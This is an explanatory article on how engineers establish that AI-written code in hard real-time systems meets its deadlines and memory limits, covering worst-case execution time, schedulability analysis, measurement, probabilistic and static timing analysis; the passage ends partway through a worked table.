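# Verifying the timing, memory and resource use of AI-written code in hard real-time systems

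## Why a correct program can still fail: deadlines, memory and other resources

A real-time system is a computer system that must produce correct results by set deadlines. Most are embedded in a larger machine, such as a car, an aircraft or a production line, and help to control it. The software runs as a set of control tasks. Each task reads sensors, computes a command, sends it to a motor or a valve, and repeats the cycle a few milliseconds later.

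The time limits can be very short. *Static Timing Analysis of Hard Real-Time Systems* (Wilhelm) gives the examples of a side airbag, which has to react in under 10 milliseconds, and tasks tied to the rotation of an engine's crankshaft, which have less than 45 microseconds. If an airbag controller interprets an impact correctly but takes 14 milliseconds to issue the command to inflate, a test that compares the command with the expected output would pass, but the airbag may open too late to protect anyone. *Fundamental Design Problems of Distributed Systems for the Hard-Real-Time Environment* (Mok, 1983) makes the general point that a program that implements the intended algorithm may not function correctly if the timing it assumes does not hold.

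Engineers therefore separate functional requirements from nonfunctional ones. Functional requirements cover which output a program gives for which input. A functional test checks them by running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the right answers. Nonfunctional requirements cover how long the program takes, how much memory it needs, and how much it uses other resources such as battery charge or a shared data link.

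Large language models now write some of this software. AI-written code is source code that a model produces from instructions in ordinary language, either alone or as an agent that runs tools and revises its work. Whether engineers can hold this code to the same time and memory limits as human-written code depends on what those limits are and how engineers establish that a program stays within them.

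### Hard and soft deadlines

A deadline is the latest time, measured from the request for a task, by which the task must finish. In 1973, Liu and Layland's *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* distinguished hard real-time environments, which must guarantee service within a fixed time, from soft ones, where a statistical distribution of response times is acceptable. Audsley and Burns's *Real-Time System Scheduling* shows the same distinction by plotting the value of a result against time. After a soft deadline, the value declines but stays above zero, as when a late video frame makes the picture stutter. After a hard deadline, the value is zero, or negative in a safety-critical system, where a late command can do damage.

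Audsley and Burns use the term "hard real-time system" only for cases where that damage could be catastrophic. For software in general, it is more useful to define the term somewhat more broadly, as a system in which a single missed deadline counts as a failure.

On that definition, average speed is poor evidence that a system will meet its deadlines. Audsley and Burns describe a task that needs 100 milliseconds of processor time each second on average, and 300 in extreme cases. If the designer reserves 150, the system may work nearly all the time, which could be good enough under a soft deadline. Under a hard deadline, the designer has to determine the 300-millisecond maximum and reserve that much. According to Audsley and Burns, designers traditionally concentrated on functional requirements and checked timing by simulation and testing. When a system missed its deadlines, they upgraded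 the hardware, changed the software or relaxed the requirements.

### Execution time and memory

The designer needs to know the worst-case execution time (WCET), which is the longest time a task can take on given hardware, over all inputs and all starting states of the machine. Designers can rarely observe it directly. They could time a single run if they knew which input and starting state produced the worst case, but *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, explains that this combination is usually unknown and hard to derive, and that there are too many combinations to try them all.

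Engineers use two other numbers in place of the true WCET. The observed maximum is the longest time in a set of measurements, and it may be lower than the true WCET. A WCET bound is a computed number that the true WCET cannot exceed if the assumptions of the analysis hold. The bound is usually higher than the true WCET. Wilhelm and colleagues complain that the literature has often used one name for both the true worst case and estimates of it. The difference matters because relying on an observed maximum can lead to missed deadlines, while relying on a bound can reserve more processor time than the program needs.

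Execution time varies for two reasons. Different inputs make the program take different paths and repeat its loops a different number of times. The time an instruction takes also depends on what the processor did just before. For example, the instruction's data may or may not already be in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used items. According to Wilhelm and colleagues, the time for an individual instruction varies by several orders of magnitude on modern processors.

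No method can compute an upper bound on running time for every possible program, because that would require deciding whether any given program ever stops, a problem with no general solution. Real-time programmers therefore restrict the code they write. They give every loop a loop bound, the maximum number of times it can repeat, and either avoid recursion or limit it to a fixed depth. A timing guarantee thus depends partly on how the source code is written, and a language model that writes a loop without a bound can remove the guarantee even though the code still passes every functional test.

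A correct program can also run out of memory. The stack holds the local variables and return addresses of functions in progress, so it grows with each call and shrinks with each return. On a small embedded processor the designer usually fixes its size in advance, and it must have room for the deepest chain of calls, with an interrupt arriving at the worst moment. If it is too small, the program may overwrite neighbouring data, sometimes with no immediate sign of error. The heap is the region from which a program requests and releases blocks of memory as it runs. It can run out because the program fails to release blocks, or because the free space has broken into pieces too small to use. A leak of a few bytes a minute will not show in a ten-second test, but it may stop a controller that has to run for months. Heap requests can also take a variable amount of time, so using the heap can cause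 timing problems.

### From execution times to deadlines

Several tasks normally share a processor, so whether a task meets its deadline depends on the other tasks as well as its own WCET. Schedulability analysis takes the WCETs as given and determines whether every task in the set will meet its deadline.

In a common arrangement, each task has a fixed priority, and a task that is ready to run interrupts any running task of lower priority. Liu and Layland proved two results about this arrangement. First, a task takes longest to finish when it is requested at the same moment as all the tasks of higher priority. Second, if each task must finish before its next request, giving higher priority to tasks with shorter periods meets all the deadlines whenever any fixed priority order can.

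Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, give an equation for the response time of each task under these conditions. In its simplest form it reads:

Rᵢ = Cᵢ + Σ ⌈Rᵢ / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

- Rᵢ is the worst-case response time of task i, from the request for it to its completion.
- Cᵢ is the WCET of task i when nothing interrupts it, and Cⱼ is the same for task j.
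- Tⱼ is the period of task j, the shortest time between two requests for it.
- ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number, so ⌈Rᵢ / Tⱼ⌉ counts how many runs of task j can delay task i.
- Σ adds up these delays over every task j with a higher priority than task i.

The unknown Rᵢ appears on both sides of the equation, so the analyst solves it iteratively, putting a guess into the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess until the value stops changing or exceeds the deadline. A fuller version of the equation adds the time a task may wait for a lower-priority task to release a shared resource, which is zero here.

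Take three tasks, with times in milliseconds and each deadline equal to the period.

| Task | WCET (C) | Period and deadline (T) | Response time (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest priority) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 (lowest priority) | 3 | 11 | 10 |

The calculation for task 3 starts with its own running time of 3 milliseconds. Tasks 1 and 2 each run once in that time, which brings the total to 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. In 6 milliseconds task 1 runs twice, so the total rises to 7. In 7 milliseconds task 2 also runs twice, so the total rises to 9. In 9 milliseconds task 1 runs three times, so the total rises to 10. Neither task runs again within 10 milliseconds, so the total stays at 3 + (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 10. Task 3 therefore responds in 10 milliseconds and meets its deadline of 11.

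Now suppose that the 2 milliseconds for task 2 was only the longest time observed, and that a rare input makes the task take 3. Task 2 still responds in 4 milliseconds, within its limit of 6. But task 3 has to wait for two of these longer runs, so its response time becomes 3 + (3 × 1) + (2 × 3) = 12 milliseconds. It misses its deadline even though its own code and WCET are correct. An engineer who timed task 3 alone would not find the problem, because the task would still run in 3 milliseconds.

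In this example, task 2 can exceed its estimate by no more than half a millisecond. Task 3 has 1 millisecond to spare, but task 2 runs twice while task 3 is waiting, so any overrun counts double. Task 3 can miss its deadline even when the processor is not overloaded. Liu and Layland measure load by adding up C/T for all tasks. With task 2 at 3 milliseconds, the load is 102%, more than any processor can sustain, but at 2.6 milliseconds the load is about 96% and task 3 is already late. In an example from Audsley and colleagues, one task runs 2 units longer and the lowest-priority task finishes 4 units later, because the delay gives a third task time to interrupt the lowest-priority task a second time.

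### AI-written code in embedded systems

Embedded software developers were slow to adopt language models, partly because of these constraints, but they are adopting them now. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper on language models in safety-critical engineering, attributes the interest to the models' rapidly growing capabilities, and warns that they remain prone to errors. In a survey by RunSafe Security, a company that sells protection for embedded software, 80.5% of respondents said they use AI tools in embedded development, and 83.5% said they have put AI-generated code into production systems, according to Smart Industry's *AI is well out of experimental stages and into embedded operational reality*. The second figure may be larger because some respondents counted code from suppliers or from earlier trials. The devices include medical equipment, vehicles and power grid equipment, according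 to Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*.

Speed is much of the attraction of AI-written code. *The best thing that you can do for your career is to* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joydip Saha, a manager at the carmaker Stellantis, said a team had used AI tools to build a hands-free driving system in six weeks, where a similar project used to take a year or 18 months. AI4SDV, a European project with more than 50 partners, expects AI to support up to 80% of engineering tasks for vehicle software in the long term. Jan Reich of Fraunhofer IESE (2026), a German research institute in the project, says there is little point in writing software much faster if the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, lags months behind.

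Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, interviewed ten senior experts at four companies and found teams writing instruction files that tell AI agents about timing constraints and hardware dependencies. Teams also gave the agents access to a compiler so that they could correct their own errors. Both steps seem sensible, but neither establishes that the code meets its timing constraints. An instruction file only states the constraints, and a compiler ordinarily checks whether source code translates into machine instructions, without calculating its worst-case execution time (WCET).

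### Four questions to ask of evidence

The evidence for such code ranges from test logs and timing measurements to computed bounds, certificates and proofs. To compare these, a reader can ask which executions the evidence covers, which hardware it depends on, who supplies its inputs, and what it leaves out.

The 2 and 3 millisecond figures in the example differ because they cover different sets of runs. Measurements cover only the runs that somebody made, while static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can cover every run under its stated assumptions.

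A WCET is defined only for a program on a particular processor, not for source code alone. *RAC* (2026) evaluates eight models on 141 embedded coding tasks for four microcontrollers (small single-chip computers). It notes that the same requested behaviour may require different programs on different chips, because chips differ in which memory their parts can reach and in how they handle caches and interrupts.

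The inputs to an analysis are easy to overlook. Audsley and colleagues take the WCET as known in advance "by some means", and their equation is exact only if that number is right. Somebody also has to state the periods and, in many cases, the loop bounds. Traditionally, the engineer who wrote the loop could do this. With AI-written code, it may be someone who has only read the code, or the model itself. If it is the model, one misunderstanding can enter both the program and its analysis. Saha does not let engineers use AI to design a system's architecture, arguing that they would forget how to debug it. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, built a coding assistant for the automotive supplier AUMOVIO. They reasoned that a model judges poorly whether its own output needs a closer look, so they gave developers a checking tool to run themselves.

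Even an exact calculation can leave out a delay that causes a missed deadline. Audsley and colleagues consider a task that needs 6 units of time and has a deadline of 10, below a higher-priority task that needs 3 units in every 12. The equation gives the lower-priority task a response time of 9. But if the higher-priority task sometimes has to wait up to 4 units for a message before it can start, a late run and the next on-time run can both hold up the lower-priority task. Its response time then rises to 12 and it misses its deadline, even though every WCET is correct.

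Benchmarks have similar omissions. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RealEmbedBench*, state that embedded code must meet timing constraints as well as be functionally correct. To choose the benchmark's tasks, they grouped 125 posts from embedded developers by the problem each described and used the three most common categories. Scheduling and task management came fourth, with 15 posts, so a high score is weak evidence that a set of real-time tasks would meet its deadlines.

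## What tests and timing measurements can and cannot show

A requirement that a controller respond within 10 milliseconds applies to every input it may receive and every state its processor may be in. A test covers only a few of these, and a functional test does not check timing.

*A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, 2019) points out that a program's timing depends partly on hardware state that has no effect on its output. This state includes the contents of the caches and of the pipeline, where the processor works on several instructions at once. Activity on the chip's other cores can also delay a program without changing its output.

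A test that checks only a program's output can pass code that misses its deadline. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (Takano, 2026) compares two versions of a program from Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles. The program finds the vehicle's position by matching each laser scan to a map, and it has 100 milliseconds before the next scan arrives. On ten test inputs, the existing C++ version and a new Rust version computed positions that agreed to within a thousandth of a millimetre. But on one of those inputs, the C++ version typically took 102 milliseconds, while the Rust version took 8.

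The input affected the running time even more. The Rust version's median time was 7.7 milliseconds on its fastest input, and its longest run on any input took 610.5 milliseconds on the same processor core. The shape of the scene determines how many times the program repeats its calculation and how many pieces of the map it compares with each point. Takano built several of these inputs to be slow, so the range does not represent ordinary driving.

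### Rare slow runs

Suppose one run in 100,000 takes a path that misses the deadline. The probability that 10,000 independent test runs all avoid this path is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 0.90. In the other 10% of cases, at least one test takes the slow path, but a functional test still passes if the answer is right. In service, a control loop that runs 100 times a second makes 100,000 runs about every 17 minutes, so it misses its deadline about that often.

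If engineers time n independent runs and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This "rule of three" holds because, if the failure rate is p, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3.

By this rule, 10,000 timed runs without a late result show only that fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000 are late. At 100 runs a second, that test takes 100 seconds, and the code could still run late every 33 seconds on average. However long the test, if no run is late, the average time between late runs could still be as short as a third of the test's length. To have a 95% chance of catching the one-in-100,000 path, engineers need about 300,000 timed runs, which take 50 minutes at the same rate.

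Fifty minutes of testing is easy to arrange, but the calculation assumes that the test runs are representative of runs in service. If the slow path runs only after a sensor fault that the test equipment never produces, more testing of the same kind will not find it.

Testing also becomes impractical when the permitted failure rate is very low. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to demonstrate the reliability that aircraft control requires. If each input causes a failure with probability p, and the program receives K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is:

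P = 1 − (1 − p)^(K × t)

One example is a system that receives 10 inputs a second and is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. The permitted failure probability for each input is then about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours. A single failure would take an average of about 1.1 million years to appear with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. By the rule of three, a failure-free test would have to run three times as long to support the claim at 95% confidence.

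Butler and Finelli considered several ways to shorten the test:

- **Extrapolating from bug fixes.** A program's failure rate falls as developers find and remove bugs, and a statistical model can project the trend. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an earlier experiment. For one program, the model predicted that developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take 340,000 years.
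- **Testing faster than real time.** A system that receives one input a day could be tested in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight control system receives 10 inputs a second or more, and its tests usually take at least as long as real operation.
- **Voting among several versions.** If separately written programs fail independently, a majority vote will rarely be wrong. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict.

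A team that used a language model to write three versions of a controller and took a vote among their outputs would also have to show that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a lower reliability requirement or give up trying to demonstrate reliability by experiment.

In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood finds that the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues more optimistically that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. These views are compatible because the difficulty depends on the reliability target. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of testing without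 a failure, which ten test rigs could complete in under two weeks.

### Measuring execution time

To measure a task's execution time, engineers choose a set of inputs and starting conditions, run the task on the target hardware, and record how long each run takes. The simplest way to record the time is to add code, called instrumentation, that reads a clock or processor cycle counter at the start and end of the task. This code itself takes some time to run. According to Wilhelm and colleagues, engineers can avoid this overhead with a logic analyser, an external instrument that records the processor's signals, or with the tracing circuits built into some processors, though these circuits do not always give exact times.

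Takano's measurements show how much care timing a program can take. Takano reserved one core for the program, fixed its clock speed, and moved nearly all interrupts to other cores. In each of three sessions, Takano ran each version on each input 10 times to warm up and then 1,000 times with timing, restarting the computer between sessions. This gave 3,000 timed runs for each version and input.

Engineers often add a safety margin, such as 20%, to the longest execution time they observe and treat the result as the worst-case execution time (WCET). Davis and Cucu-Grosjean note that this margin comes from industrial practice and engineering judgement and does not guarantee an upper bound. Hamburg University of Technology's *Overview on Static Timing Analysis* calls the practice "highly unsafe" because nothing shows that the chosen inputs lead to the worst case.

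Takano chose two scans from a recorded drive through Istanbul. In 100 runs on the scan with the median processing time, the Rust version never took longer than 6.7 milliseconds. Adding a 20% margin would give an estimated limit of about 8 milliseconds. But the slowest scan took up to 55.6 milliseconds, almost seven times that limit. Repeating one input many times gives consistent results, which can make an estimate look more reliable than it is. A margin allows for small variations on the paths that engineers measured, but it may be far too small for a path they missed. The same caution applies to a "worst-case" time reported for AI-written firmware if it comes from measurements.

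Engineers can search for slow inputs instead of relying on typical ones. Takano used a program that repeatedly altered an input and kept the changes that increased the amount of work. It counted operations rather than time, because timings vary from run to run. One input reached the Rust version's maximum of 3,968,000 map comparisons (2,000 points × 64 map cells × 31 passes). But the Rust version took longest on a different input, which needed fewer comparisons and more searching through the map. An input that maximises one kind of work may therefore not produce the WCET.

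### Combining measurements of parts

Testing every path through a program is rarely possible, because the number of paths can double with each branch. Hybrid methods therefore time short pieces of code and use those measurements to calculate the time for the whole program. Rapita Systems, which sells a tool of this kind, describes the procedure in *Importance of Worst-Case Execution Time*. The tool times each stretch of code between decision points during tests on the target hardware. It then works out which stretches can follow one another and combines their times to find the complete path that takes the longest.

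Consider a program with two branches, one after the other. Depending on the input, the code after the first branch takes 2 or 5 microseconds and the code after the second takes 3 or 7. If the tests include one run of 5 + 3 = 8 microseconds and one of 2 + 7 = 9, but none in which both parts are slow, the observed maximum is 9 microseconds. A hybrid tool adds the longest time for each part and reports 12, which covers the path that the tests missed. If the tool can establish that the two slow parts never occur in the same run, it excludes that combination.

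The tests then have to run every piece of code, but not every combination of pieces. The method's weakness is that the time for one piece can depend on what ran before it. In the example, the slow part of the first branch might push data that the second part needs out of the cache, so that the second part takes 10 microseconds instead of 7. The true maximum would then be 15 microseconds, not the estimated 12. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean conclude that today's hybrid methods generally cannot guarantee an upper bound, though these methods may give more accurate estimates than measurements of whole runs do.

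Starting every measurement from the worst hardware state would solve this problem, but on many processors that state is hard to identify. An empty cache is not always the worst case, even though the processor then has to fetch everything from slower memory. Wilhelm and colleagues describe a case on the Motorola ColdFire 5307 in which a cache miss made the whole task faster. The processor predicts which way a branch will go and fetches instructions in advance. A wrong prediction wastes time and fills the cache with unneeded instructions. The delay from the cache miss prevented this prefetching, which would have added more time than the miss did. Such effects are called timing anomalies.

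Measuring a few paths through a program can be enough to predict the timing of the rest. *Sciduction* (2012) describes GameTime, a tool that measured 9 of the 256 paths through a function used in cryptography. From these it predicted the execution times of all 256 paths and correctly identified the slowest input. GameTime's guarantee is probabilistic and holds only if the tool's assumption about the structure of the hardware's timing is correct.

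### Probabilistic timing analysis

Another approach is to estimate how often a task will exceed a given time. The result is a probabilistic worst-case execution time (pWCET), which gives, for any time limit, an upper bound on the probability that a randomly chosen run takes longer, whatever the operating conditions.

Davis and Cucu-Grosjean give the example of a program with four paths that take 10, 20, 30 and 40 units of time. The program takes the longest path only after a fault, which happens in at most 1% of runs. Its WCET is 40, and its pWCET also includes the bound that at most 1% of runs take longer than 30. But the faults may come in clusters, so we can't tell from the 1% bound whether the 40-unit runs will follow one another. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean argue that many hard real-time systems can in practice survive a few late runs in a row but not a long series of them, so clustering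 can matter as much as the average rate.

The probabilities of interest usually lie between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹⁵, and engineers cannot make enough runs to observe the lowest of these directly. Most methods therefore use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the probability of values larger than any in the sample. The analysis has five steps:

1. Run the program many times and record the execution times.
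2. Use statistical tests to check that the theory applies to the data.
3. Divide the times into blocks and keep the longest from each block, or keep every time above a chosen threshold.
4. Fit an extreme value distribution to these times and check how well it fits.
5. Read off the time that a run should exceed only with the target probability, such as 10⁻⁹.

In its basic form, the theory assumes that execution times are independent and come from the same distribution. Takano's measurements did not satisfy this assumption, because the correlation between runs in the same series reached 0.74, where independent runs would give about 0.03. Takano therefore reported no estimates from the method. One of the rejected estimates was only 6.5% above the observed maximum, so it would have looked plausible without the check. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean note that later versions of the theory allow for dependence,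 provided the statistical pattern does not change over time.

The analyst must also choose the shape of the distribution and the threshold above which to fit it. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) cites research on an embedded platform whose execution times could follow any of three extreme value distributions, so assuming one could produce an unsafe estimate. *Probabilistic Models for the Execution Time in Stochastic Scheduling* (2020) cites a study by Lima and colleagues in which real execution times often violated the assumptions of extreme value theory, although the method helped in some cases.

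Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, point out that no definitive rule exists for choosing the threshold. They avoid the choice by using a mathematical inequality that limits how often a quantity can far exceed its average. An earlier method of this kind was very cautious for one Autoware task, where its estimate at a probability of one in a thousand was about twice the longest time observed. Toba and colleagues obtain closer estimates by reducing the influence of extreme values. However, the inequality holds for the true average, which the analyst has to estimate from measurements. That estimate, too, leaves out any slow path that never ran in the tests.

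A probabilistic worst-case execution time (pWCET) is valid only for conditions that the measured runs represent, and there may be no single set of runs that represents all the conditions a system will meet. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean regard this as a key open problem. Some researchers have proposed processors whose caches store and discard data at random, so that timing depends less on what the program did before. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean explain that such a cache can make many, though not all, sequences of memory accesses equivalent for timing purposes. A smaller sample can then represent more of the possible runs.

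Reineke (2014) disputes the value of randomized caches in the paper *Randomized Caches Considered Harmful in Hard Real-Time Systems*. Reineke identifies sequences of memory accesses, of a kind that loops can produce, on which measurement-based probabilistic analysis fails, gives a wrong answer or is highly imprecise if the cache places data at random. Reineke also argues that the method works just as well, within its existing restrictions, on an ordinary cache that discards the least recently used data. Supporters of the method replied that these concerns need answers, but that random caches are only one aid to it.

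Companies that sell timing tools also disagree. In the mailing-list discussion *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Broster argues that engineers can reliably calculate the probability of a late result, even when it is well below 10⁻⁹ an hour. Broster was general manager of Rapita Systems, which sells measurement tools. Kästner (2015), of the static analysis company AbsInt, replies that if a processor is too unpredictable for a guarantee, engineers should choose a more predictable one and prove a bound. Abella, Hardy and colleagues (2014), in *On the Comparison of Deterministic and Probabilistic WCET Estimation Techniques*, treat the choice between deterministic and probabilistic methods as a trade-off between how close the estimates are to the true WCET, which hardware the method can handle, and how much information it needs.

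Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can show a reliability model is wrong at failure rates high enough to observe, but cannot confirm that it is right at 10⁻⁹. Testing Broster's final number directly would take too long, so the claim depends on whether its assumptions hold for the particular program and processor.

### Interference between cores

Most of these methods assume that the program runs alone. On a multicore processor, each core usually has a small cache of its own but shares a larger cache, the connections to memory and the memory itself with the other cores. A program on one core can push another program's data out of the shared cache or make that program wait for memory, even if the two share no code or data. The delay depends on the exact timing of their memory accesses, which can change from run to run.

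Published figures for the slowdown vary widely. Takano measured the scan matcher on a reserved core of an AMD Ryzen 9 processor while another program, sharing the largest cache, heavily loaded one resource at a time. The longest observed run time rose by at most 7.3% for the C++ version and 3.0% for the Rust version, with both increases occurring when the other program used as much memory bandwidth as it could. These results come from one application on one chip, and Takano does not present them as upper bounds.

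Electronic Design's *Don't Do It* (2026), written by an engineer at the tool company TASKING, reports that competition for shared caches and memory can increase execution times "sometimes by 40% or more in real systems", but does not describe the experiment behind this figure. It also cites a study by the tool company LDRA and the US Army, but gives 40% first as the share of performance problems caused by timing faults and then as an increase in execution time. The figure is therefore much weaker evidence than Takano's, although larger slowdowns are plausible for programs that depend more heavily on memory.

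The difference between 7% and 40% could decide whether a system meets its deadlines. In the earlier example of three tasks sharing a processor, the lowest-priority task responded in 10 milliseconds and had a deadline of 11. If all three tasks took 7.3% longer, that task would respond in about 10.7 milliseconds and still meet its deadline. If they took 40% longer, they would need about 120% of the processor's capacity, and the system would miss deadlines repeatedly.

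Laboratory conditions may also fail to represent the worst case. Takano ran C++ and Rust versions of a program on five inputs, using the same compiled code both on the reserved core and under the ordinary Linux scheduler. The C++ version's longest observed time was up to 23% lower under the ordinary scheduler, although the reserved core might be expected to be faster. The Rust version's longest time hardly changed. Takano could not identify the cause. An engineer therefore cannot measure a program in isolation and apply a standard correction for the real system.

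Developers can reduce interference by reserving part of the shared cache for each core, keeping a task's data small enough to fit in its own core's cache, or switching off a shared cache. Electronic Design recommends repeating the measurements under full load after any such change, and aviation guidance on multicore processors also calls for evidence about interference.

### What measurement does better than static analysis

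Measurement is well suited to finding violations. If a single run misses its deadline under conditions that can occur in service, the system does not meet its requirement, and showing this takes no model of the processor. Takano replayed scans from the Istanbul drive, deliberately giving the program poor initial guesses of the vehicle's position. Of the 501 scans that overlapped the available map, the C++ version took more than 100 milliseconds on 284, and the Rust version on none. In a more realistic replay, with the rest of the positioning system running, the C++ version was late on only three or four scans in each run, all while the system was recovering its position.

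Measurement also works on processors whose internal design is secret, whereas static analysis needs a model of the caches, pipeline and memory. Reymond, Amalou and Puaut (2024) note in *WORTEX* that manufacturers may withhold the necessary details to protect their intellectual property, and that even with full documentation, building and checking a model takes a long time. Engineers can instead measure each basic block, a sequence of instructions with no branches inside it, and combine the results. But they have to run every block often enough to observe its longest time, and repeat the work whenever the program changes. Repeating the measurements could be a considerable burden with AI agents, which may revise a program many times in one session.

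Reymond and colleagues reduce this work by training machine learning models on measurements of about 30,000 basic blocks from existing programs, then using the models to predict the execution times of new blocks. On a simple microcontroller with predictable timing, the models never underestimated the measured times. This may not hold on more complex processors, where a block's time depends more on what ran before it.

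According to Wilhelm and colleagues, supporters of measurement also claim that its estimates are closer to the true WCET than static bounds, especially on complex processors. This is hard to verify because the true WCET is usually unknown. However, engineers can use measurements to check a static analysis. If a run takes longer than the computed bound, either the analysis or one of its assumptions is wrong. If every run takes far less time than the bound, the bound may be too high to be useful, or the tests may have missed the slow paths.

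These results apply only to the hardware that the engineers measured. When Takano moved the Rust version to a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, it performed exactly the same counted operations on all eight inputs tested, but its longest runs took 12 to 18 times as long. The code itself limits the number of operations by capping the number of points, map cells and repetitions. Takano suggests that, on a processor with predictable timing, engineers could combine these limits with a proven maximum time for each operation to calculate a WCET bound.

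## How static analysis computes a bound on execution time

A static analyzer computes a bound on worst-case execution time (WCET) from the program, a model of the processor and facts that engineers supply. It works with sets of inputs and starting states rather than examining them one by one. Where it lacks information, it has to allow for every possibility, which raises the bound.

The bound normally applies to one task running without interruption. Schedulability analysis then accounts for the other tasks on the same core, and engineers have to allow separately for interference from other cores.

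### Reconstructing the program

Most WCET tools analyse the executable, the machine code that the processor will run. Source code does not show which values the compiler keeps in registers or where instructions and data will sit in memory, and both affect timing.

The analyzer decodes the machine code, divides it into basic blocks, and links each block to every block that can run next, which produces a control-flow graph. The graph must contain every path the program can take. It may also contain paths the program never takes, which can raise the bound but cannot make it unsafe.

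Most branch instructions include their destination, but an indirect jump or call reads it from a register or memory at run time. According to Wilhelm and colleagues, indirect jumps come mainly from switch statements, and indirect calls come from function pointers and from virtual functions in object-oriented languages. If the analyzer cannot find every possible destination, part of the program is missing from the graph, and an engineer has to list the destinations by hand.

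### Bounding loops and tracking values

A graph with a loop has infinitely many paths, so the analyzer cannot produce a finite bound until every loop has a loop bound. It can usually calculate one for simple counting loops. Bound-T, a tool first developed for spacecraft software, looks for a variable that changes by a limited, nonzero amount on every pass. If the variable starts at 0, rises by at least 5 each time and ends the loop when it reaches 100, the loop can repeat at most 20 times.

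Value analysis finds the limits on such variables by calculating a range for each register and variable at each point in the program. It is usually a form of abstract interpretation, a sound method that tracks sets of possible values rather than single values. Suppose a sensor reading is a whole number from 0 to 200, and the program halves it if it is above 100 and otherwise adds 10. The first branch gives a value from 50 to 100, and the second gives a value from 10 to 110. Where the branches meet again, the analysis combines these into a single range from 10 to 110. If the resulting value sets how many times a later loop repeats, the loop bound is 110.

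Value analysis also shows which memory addresses an instruction can access, and the analyzer needs these to predict the contents of the cache. It can rule out some paths too. If a variable is always below 111, a branch that requires it to be 150 can never run, so the analyzer can leave it out.

### Predicting cache hits and misses

The analyzer next has to determine which memory accesses will find their data in the cache. *Model Checking of Cache for WCET Analysis Refinement* (2017) describes the usual method, which combines two abstract interpretations. Must analysis finds the memory blocks that are in the cache on every path to a given instruction, so an access to one of them is a certain hit. May analysis finds the blocks that could be there on at least one path, so an access to any other block is a certain miss. All remaining accesses are classified as "unknown".

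In a simple example, a cache starts empty, holds four blocks and, when full, discards the least recently used one. The program loads block a, then takes one of two branches. One loads b, and the other loads c and d. When the branches meet, at most two other blocks have entered the cache since a, so a is still there and the next access to it is certain to hit. Blocks b, c and d are each loaded on only one path, so an access to any of them could hit or miss. An access to a fifth block, which the program has never loaded, is certain to miss.

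An instruction often takes longer on the first pass through a loop, because the cache does not yet hold its data. Analyzers therefore commonly treat the first pass separately from the others. Wilhelm and colleagues consider a loop of 100 passes in which one pass takes twice as long as each of the others. If that pass takes 100 cycles, the whole loop takes 5,050 cycles, but an analyzer that uses the longest time for every pass computes a bound of 10,000.

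### Timing the blocks, and timing anomalies

The analyzer uses the cache results to compute a maximum time for each basic block. On a simple processor, it adds up the times of the instructions. On a pipelined processor, it must also determine how instructions overlap and when one has to wait for another.

When the analysis cannot tell whether a memory access will hit the cache, assuming a miss is unsafe on some processors, even though a miss takes longer than a hit. On the ColdFire 5307, for example, a cache miss can make the whole task faster. This is a timing anomaly, in which a locally faster event lengthens the whole run.

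Anomalies can also arise from the order in which instructions use parts of the processor. Imagine a processor with two units and four operations:

- A runs on unit 1 and takes 2 or 4 cycles, depending on whether its data is in the cache.
- B needs A's result and takes 3 cycles on unit 2.
- C becomes ready at cycle 3 and takes 4 cycles on unit 2.
- D needs C's result and takes 4 cycles on unit 1.

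If A takes 4 cycles, C starts on unit 2 at cycle 3 and finishes at cycle 7. D then runs until cycle 11, while B runs on unit 2 and finishes at cycle 10. If A takes only 2 cycles, B is ready first and occupies unit 2 from cycle 2 to cycle 5. C has to wait, so it finishes at cycle 9 and D finishes at cycle 13, which makes the whole sequence 2 cycles longer even though A took 2 cycles less.

An analyzer for such a processor has to follow both outcomes at each step, not just the slower one, so the number of processor states can grow very quickly. Feuilletin, Leothaud and colleagues (2026) keep the number manageable in *WCET Analysis of HLS-Generated Processors Using Abstract Interpretation* by merging states as they explore each block. They also allow parts of a state to be marked unknown, meaning that those parts could have any of their possible values.

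### Finding the costliest path

The last step is to find the path with the greatest total time. Most tools use implicit path enumeration, which calculates how many times each block runs on that path without listing every possible path.

An example program runs an entry block, repeats a loop up to 20 times and then runs an exit block. Each pass through the loop runs either a fast body or a slow one.

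| Block | Cycles each time | Number of times it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 10 | E |
| Loop test | 3 | T |
| Fast body | 12 | F |
| Slow body | 90 | S |
| Exit | 5 | X |

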